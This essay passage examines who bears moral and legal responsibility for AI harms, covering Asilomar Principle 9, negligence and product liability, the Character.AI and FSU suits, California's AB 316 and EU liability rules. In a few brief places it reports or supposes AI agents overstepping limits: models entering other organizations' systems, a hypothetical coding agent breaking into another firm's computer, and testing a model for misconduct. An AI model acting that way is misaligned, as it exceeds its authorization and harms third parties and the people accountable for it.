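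For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (2023), David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 people who build AI in industry, universities and open-source projects about the questions they are meant to answer under responsible AI guidelines. The engineers often thought that these questions were not theirs to answer, or that they lacked the power or ability to answer them. They tended to see anticipating harm as the job of whoever came before or after them in the supply chain. Modular design encourages this view, because it is largely meant to let engineers build a good component without knowing what the finished product is for.

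Twenty-seven interviews cannot establish how common this attitude is, and an engineer who disowns a responsibility may still have it. But the findings pose a problem for Principle 9, because designers and builders can accept it while each assumes that it mainly concerns someone else. Greene predicted this in his interview with Conn. His hope that naming designers and builders would solve the problem looks too optimistic if most of them see themselves as makers of parts.

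The usual philosophical reply is that a person's responsibility does not shrink because others share it. The Rules of 2010 took this position, and Kiener applies it to AI. When an autonomous truck kills a pedestrian, he points out, the software engineers, testers, compliance officers and designers of the driver's display may all have had an obligation to guard against such accidents. If each of them also helped cause the accident, each must answer for it. In his view, this creates an abundance of responsible people instead of a responsibility gap, and the difficulty is how to deal with so many.

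Dividing responsibility among many people describes most accidents better than blaming one person, but it may not help the victim's family much. Twenty people can each sincerely explain their small part in a death without any of them being able to prevent the next one. Someone still has to put the parts together, and usually only a company can do that. A company can also make a particular person responsible, before an accident, for checking how the components work together.

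The misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular is a small example of the problem of many hands, since each could have checked the connection and neither did. Anthropic wrote in July that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This leaves open how much blame the company accepts, but it commits Anthropic to repairing everything it can reach, including how it supervises outside firms, without first settling who was at fault for what. That is probably the right response to a forward-looking duty, though the organizations whose systems the models entered may reasonably also want to know who was at fault.

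### Principles without penalties

A designer who ignores Principle 9 faces no fine, loses no license and breaks no contract. One experiment gives some reason to doubt that a text of this kind changes what people do. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers what they would do in 11 short scenarios, each posing an ethical problem at work. The researchers told some participants to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional society, and observed no effect on their answers compared with those of a control group.

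The study measured answers to written scenarios, not conduct at work, and a single instruction to consider a code is a small intervention. Years of training under a code, with colleagues who take it seriously, might do more. The study is still evidence against the idea that reading the Asilomar list will change what people do, especially since the ACM's code is much longer and more specific than Principle 9.

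Norms can still have force without formal penalties. Ryan Jenkins, a philosopher who appeared with Scherer on the Future of Life Institute podcast, gave the example of the Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel landmines. The United States has not joined, but Jenkins thought so many other countries had that it would face roughly the same criticism for using such mines as if it had joined too. He also warned that such norms are fragile. Many Western scientists had assumed everyone agreed not to edit the genes of human embryos, until scientists in China announced that they had done so.

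The landmine norm has an advantage over Principle 9 because everyone can recognize when a government lays mines. Critics can shame a company for failing to "shape" a product's moral implications only if they agree on what it should have done, and they usually need information that the company holds. Informal pressure may work best at encouraging disclosure. After OpenAI disclosed an incident, its example led Anthropic to search its own records for failures, and Anthropic then urged other laboratories to conduct similar reviews. Concern for reputation or fear of regulation could have had the same effect as OpenAI's example.

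Informal pressure also has to compete with commercial pressure. Scherer told Conn that self-regulation is like the fox guarding the henhouse, since an industry has an incentive to write rules that suit itself. He was still more hopeful about AI than about earlier industries, because its largest companies seemed unusually willing to develop ethical rules and be open about their work. The release of Mythos 5 shows the limits of that willingness, since the company was testing for misconduct and publishing what it found, but still chose the more usable version for the sake of convenience.

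### Duties or authority?

Rules that builders write for themselves may also increase their power. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) argues that the 2017 conference repeated the faults of an earlier meeting at the same place. In 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg called for a voluntary halt to research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In February 1975 about 140 scientists, mostly molecular biologists, met at Asilomar with a handful of lawyers and journalists to decide how the work could resume. They recommended physical and biological barriers to contain the new organisms. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into guidelines for the research it funded.

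Many scientists remember the meeting as a triumph of responsible self-regulation. Critics object that the scientists discussed only laboratory safety, the subject they knew best, and not what the technology was for or who should decide, and that the public could only receive the experts' conclusions. Participants in a follow-up meeting in 2000, including many of the original organizers, agreed that the model no longer suited biotechnology, partly because commercial interests had created conflicts of interest.

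Blue and Hogan think the 2017 conference had the same narrow membership as Berg's and a worse conflict of interest. The organizers invited the participants, and the public had no chance to shape the agenda. Berg and his colleagues were largely publicly funded researchers, but many of those who met in 2017 had a financial stake in AI. Berg warned in 2008 that once corporate scientists dominate a field, it "will simply be too late" for this kind of self-governance. Blue and Hogan also accuse FLI of using the principles to promote longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future should be a priority, and so drawing attention away from harms that AI already causes.

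The last charge is the weakest as a criticism of the text, because most of the principles are outside the group on longer-term issues, and some deal with privacy, courts and shared prosperity. Blue and Hogan also seem to be mistaken in putting attendance at over 1,000, about ten times FLI's figure, but their point about who attended does not depend on the number. The experts came from a wider range of fields than in 1975, but the people whom AI systems judge, watch or replace had no comparable part in the drafting.

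Blue and Hogan do not discuss Principle 9, but in one respect it supports their position. They complain that talk of powerful artificial minds moves responsibility away from the companies that build and profit from these systems, and Principle 9 returns it to those companies. They would, however, object to the principle's use of the word "shape".

Although the word "responsibility" on its face imposes a duty and grants no authority, the duty is hard to carry out without something like authority, a right to make decisions that other people have to accept. A company that takes responsibility for the misuse of its coding agent has to decide which requests the agent will refuse, and so what its customers can do with it. If customers disagree about what counts as misuse, the company's view prevails.

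Principle 9 does not name anyone who could overrule a builder. A builder could meet its duty by consulting the other stakeholders, publishing its reasons and accepting outside supervision, but it could also claim to have met the duty by deciding everything alone with good intentions. The scientists of 1975 at least had a public funder that could make their advice a condition of funding and withhold money from those who didn't follow it.

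## From moral responsibility to duty of care and legal liability

Principle 9 creates no legal duty, and there is no sign that it influenced the courts and legislatures that have since dealt with harm from AI. They have mostly used tort law, which lets an injured person claim money from whoever wronged them. Judges developed most of tort law long before AI, and unlike the drafters at Asilomar, they had to decide how much care is enough and who pays when someone takes too little.

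### Negligence, defects and strict liability

To win a negligence case, a plaintiff has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and caused damage as a result. The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an analysis of an AI bill, describes a hypothetical company that sells navigation software for self-driving cars. To save money, the company skips several recommended safety steps and never properly tests the software in construction zones. A car using the software then reaches an unmarked road closure, speeds up instead of stopping and severely injures a pedestrian.

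The company owed a duty of care to the public as well as its customers. It breached that duty by leaving out tests that a reasonable company would have run. The breach caused the injury, because the accident would not have happened without the faulty software, and road closures are common enough that the company should have expected them. The damage consists of the pedestrian's medical bills, lost wages and pain.

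The best-known test for breach comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbor with nobody on board. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that leaving out a precaution is careless if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a $2 million safeguard would eliminate a 1% chance of a $500 million loss. The expected loss is $5 million, so leaving out the safeguard is careless. But if the safeguard only cut the chance to 0.8%, it would save an expected $1 million, and a company could reasonably do without it. The answer also depends on the probability of harm, which may be little more than a guess for a new kind of AI failure. If that probability were 0.01% instead of 1%, the expected loss would be only $50,000.

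In *Liability for AI Harms*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, the law professor Gabriel Weil predicted that courts would in practice ask a narrower question: whether the developer failed to use an established technique that a reasonable developer would have used and that would have prevented the injury. When a driver hits a pedestrian, courts do not ask whether the trip was worth the risk, and Weil doubts that they would ask whether it was reasonable to release a particular AI system at all, given the state of safety research. If so, a developer could satisfy negligence law, as it could satisfy Principle 9, without considering whether its product should exist.

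Product liability depends more on the condition of the product than on the maker's conduct. American lawyers distinguish three kinds of defect: manufacturing defects, inadequate warnings and defective designs. An individual unit has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its specifications, and the maker is strictly liable however careful the quality control was. Weil thinks this will rarely matter for AI, where the equivalent would be shipping a copy of a model with the wrong weights, the numbers it learned in training. Whether a design is defective usually depends on whether a reasonable alternative would have prevented the injury without raising the price or reducing performance too much, so this test repeats much of the negligence inquiry.

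The law is stricter about abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. The tiger's owner is liable for a bite no matter how good the cage was. Weil thinks existing doctrine could cover training and releasing the most advanced AI systems, but expects most judges to find it strange to treat software development this way.

### Use: the Character.AI case

Megan Garcia sued the makers of Character.AI, an app for talking with chatbots that play characters, in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide after months of using the app. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed. The court had to assume at that stage that her allegations were true, so its ruling of May 21, 2025 did not determine whether they were.

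The defendants argued that they owed Sewell no duty of care. Florida law does not normally hold anyone liable for another person's suicide, except those with custody of the person, such as a hospital. Garcia conceded that nobody at the company had physical custody of her son. The court found a duty on a broader ground that covers anyone whose activity creates a general and foreseeable risk to others and who can control that risk. According to Garcia, the defendants knew about the dangers and released the app anyway. The court's reasons resemble the strongest grounds for Principle 9, which are the makers' knowledge and their power over the design.

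The defendants also argued that product liability did not apply because Character.AI was a service. The court treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in its conversations. Garcia's complaints about design included the lack of age checks and the human mannerisms of the characters, which stuttered and sometimes insisted that they were real people. The distinction may be hard to apply, because a chatbot's way of talking is both a design choice and a form of expression. At that early stage of the case, the court was also not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech under the First Amendment.

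Google was also a defendant, although it said it had neither made nor distributed the app. The court allowed Garcia to sue it as the maker of a component. She alleged that Google had contributed technology to the underlying model and supplied computing services without which the product could not have existed. Character Technologies' use of similar technology that Google had made public would not have been enough. Under this reasoning, someone who publishes a free software library would therefore face much less legal risk than a company that helps fit its model into someone else's product.

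Garcia agreed to settle with the company, its two founders and Google before the case reached a verdict, according to a January 7, 2026 filing that Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The defendants also settled four other cases. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the case for good cause. Other judges can follow the May 2025 ruling but do not have to.

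### Misuse: the Florida State University shooting

In April 2025 a gunman attacked Florida State University. The widow of one of the victims sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had helped the gunman plan the attack. In September 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman was planning and had no legal duty to give any warning that might have stopped him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The widow replied that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The court appears not to have ruled on the motion as of early December 2026. A survivor, Reese Gourley, filed a separate suit in August, Cross reported in *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* (2026).

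OpenAI's first argument is about one man's plan, but the duty in Garcia's case arose from a general risk. If the court follows the same reasoning, the widow may only need to show that OpenAI could foresee some users seeking help with violence and could do something about it. She would still have to prove causation, which is harder in a misuse case because the gunman chose to commit the crime. Much may depend on whether he told ChatGPT that he planned to attack a campus or only asked ordinary questions about things like opening hours.

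State governments have taken another route. On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it is also trying to hold the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*). A federal judge sent the suit back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Eight more states sued on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes their main charge as making unfounded claims of safety. A state that can prove the public was misled may not need to show that OpenAI could have foreseen any particular crime.

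### Actions: California's AB 316

In California, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed someone may not argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. This rule, *Civil Code section 1714.46*, came from Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's bill AB 316 and took effect on January 1, 2026.

Defendants keep every other defense, and can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability, and whether someone else was partly at fault. Suppose a company's coding agent breaks into another firm's computer. The company can argue that no reasonable developer would have foreseen the break-in, or that the customer gave the agent permissions it should not have had, but it cannot escape liability by arguing that the agent chose to break in.

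The law was a precaution, since no court had yet tested the autonomy defense. Defendants in AI cases had relied on free speech, on a federal law that protects online platforms, or on the plaintiff's failure to prove negligence or a defect. TechNet, a trade group for technology executives, objected that the bill would bar arguments about foreseeability, careful design and user error, which could create strict liability. The Senate then amended the bill to clarify that other defenses remained available, which answers most of the objection.

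The same amendment limits what the law can do about a responsibility gap. The legislature's analysis suggests that the bill would stop defendants from arguing that an AI system acted unforeseeably, but the final text expressly allows evidence on foreseeability. A plaintiff still has to establish negligence, a defect or some other ground for liability. If a careful developer's system does something nobody could have expected, the plaintiff may well lose.

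Weil has worked on bills in Rhode Island and New York that would make a model's developer strictly liable when an AI system does something that would be a tort if a person did it. They would apply when neither the user nor any intermediary intended the result or could reasonably have anticipated it. Iowa's suit against OpenAI may test existing law sooner, because it has a separate count over the company's testing of autonomous agents. The state suits cite OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face incident.

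### Two attempts at general rules

California came close to enacting a specific duty of care for AI developers in 2024, when both houses passed SB 1047. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent unreasonable risks of "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Negligence law already required reasonable care from these companies, but the bill would have added written safety plans and enforcement by the state's attorney general. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings. California's later law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious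 incidents, but imposes no general duty of reasonable care.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault and extends the rules to AI and other software, according to the law blog Inside Privacy. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market from that date. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished putting the directive into law. Twelve other states had drafts, and five had made no known public progress.

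Injured people still have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link. The directive helps them by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence, and by letting courts presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. But manufacturers can escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time of release. This defense could matter a lot for AI systems whose behavior their makers cannot fully explain. States may depart from it, and Finland will continue to exclude it.

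Under the directive, a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for injuries to people, but not for money the agent loses, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains. A customer whose agent makes a disastrous payment would have to rely on a contract or on national law. The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) leaves such national claims in place.

A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made claims based on fault easier to prove, partly by letting courts presume a causal link between a defendant's fault and an AI system's output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. In Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discussed the gaps this left and the case for trying again. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies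 clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by late October 2026, centrist parties in the Parliament disagreed over whether to bring liability rules back. A Green member was unimpressed by appeals to innovation, and said that a phone charger isn't called innovative when it explodes.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) now supports *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which is much more demanding than Principle 9. The declaration came out of a January 2026 meeting in New Orleans and appeared in March. FLI wrote the preamble and is one of many organizations that endorse the declaration. Its 33 principles are divided into five groups, the last of which is about the responsibility and accountability of AI companies.

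One principle in that group would make developers and deployers legally liable for defects, for misrepresenting what their systems can do and for "inadequate safety controls". Another would impose criminal penalties on executives responsible for systems that cause catastrophic harm or for prohibited systems that target children. A third would stop deployers from using AI to avoid liability, much as AB 316 does.

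These principles focus more than Principle 9 does on the consequences companies and executives should face after they fail. They also cover deployers and address companies directly, as Havens wanted in 2017. The declaration does not refer to the Asilomar principles, so the change in FLI's position does not show that the declaration was based on them.

The declaration is no more binding than Principle 9, and its signatories, who include Megan Garcia, agree only with the "spirit" of its principles. It also leaves important legal questions open. Liability for "defects" could be strict, while liability for "inadequate safety controls" sounds more like negligence. It also does not specify how developers and deployers should divide the cost when both contributed to a harm. The Project Liberty Institute, which endorsed the declaration, noted that some of the liability provisions would need elaboration.

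The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports strong public support for holding AI builders accountable. FLI surveyed 1,004 likely US voters online on February 19 and 20, with a margin of error of 4.7 percentage points. Given two opposing statements on accountability, 72% chose the statement that AI builders should be responsible for harms, with honest reporting and clear safety standards. Another 15% preferred light oversight, with accountability focused on "real negligence and fraud".

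The wording makes the result difficult to interpret. Both options include some legal accountability, and neither exactly matched the view of someone who wanted honest reporting but only ordinary negligence liability. FLI also has a position on the question and wrote the summary. Still, the lead is too large to be sampling error, and 73% agreed with a separate statement on liability for developers and deployers. The poll is good evidence that voters want AI companies to answer for harm, but not that they prefer strict liability to negligence.

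### The case against broad developer liability

One objection is that others are often better placed than developers to prevent harm. Legal economists, following Guido Calabresi, argue that liability should fall on whoever can avoid an accident at the lowest cost. If a coding agent confuses two units in a hospital's dosing program, a pharmacist might catch the mistake in an hour, whereas the developer cannot test the agent on every hospital's system. If the developer pays for all the harm, the hospital has less reason to check. TechNet similarly complained that AB 316 put developers and users under the same liability without showing how courts should divide it between them.

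Broad liability could also change what developers offer. A company that has to pay for every misuse will want to watch its customers closely and refuse borderline requests. A developer that now lets people download its models might stop doing so. Large companies can insure themselves or absorb a lawsuit more easily than small ones, so broad liability could favor the firms that already dominate the market.

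Few of the proposals would make developers pay for everything, though these are good arguments against doing so. California courts already divide damages according to fault, so a hospital that failed to check the program could bear part of the cost. The developer may also be able to prevent a fault that recurs in thousands of hospitals at the lowest cost, since it can fix the model once. Deployers usually cannot inspect how a model was trained or see which tests it failed.

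Weil concedes even more to the objection. He focuses mainly on third parties, such as pedestrians, who never agreed to any terms with the developer, and he treats deliberate misuse separately from cases where the AI system itself goes wrong. The bills he worked on would make developers strictly liable only when no user or intermediary could reasonably have anticipated the harm. In those cases, no deployer is better placed to bear liability. The developer might be unable to prevent the harm either, but strict liability would give it a reason to consider the risk before deciding whether to release the system.

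Even strict liability gives too little incentive when the possible harm exceeds what a company can pay. In the example of the $2 million safeguard, a company with only $100 million could pay at most that much of the $500 million loss. A 1% chance of losing $100 million is an expected cost of $1 million, so the company would save money by leaving the safeguard out. Weil proposes punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, when a smaller accident shows that a company had risked a catastrophe it could not have paid for. American courts might resist such large awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and a near miss may cause very little harm to compensate.
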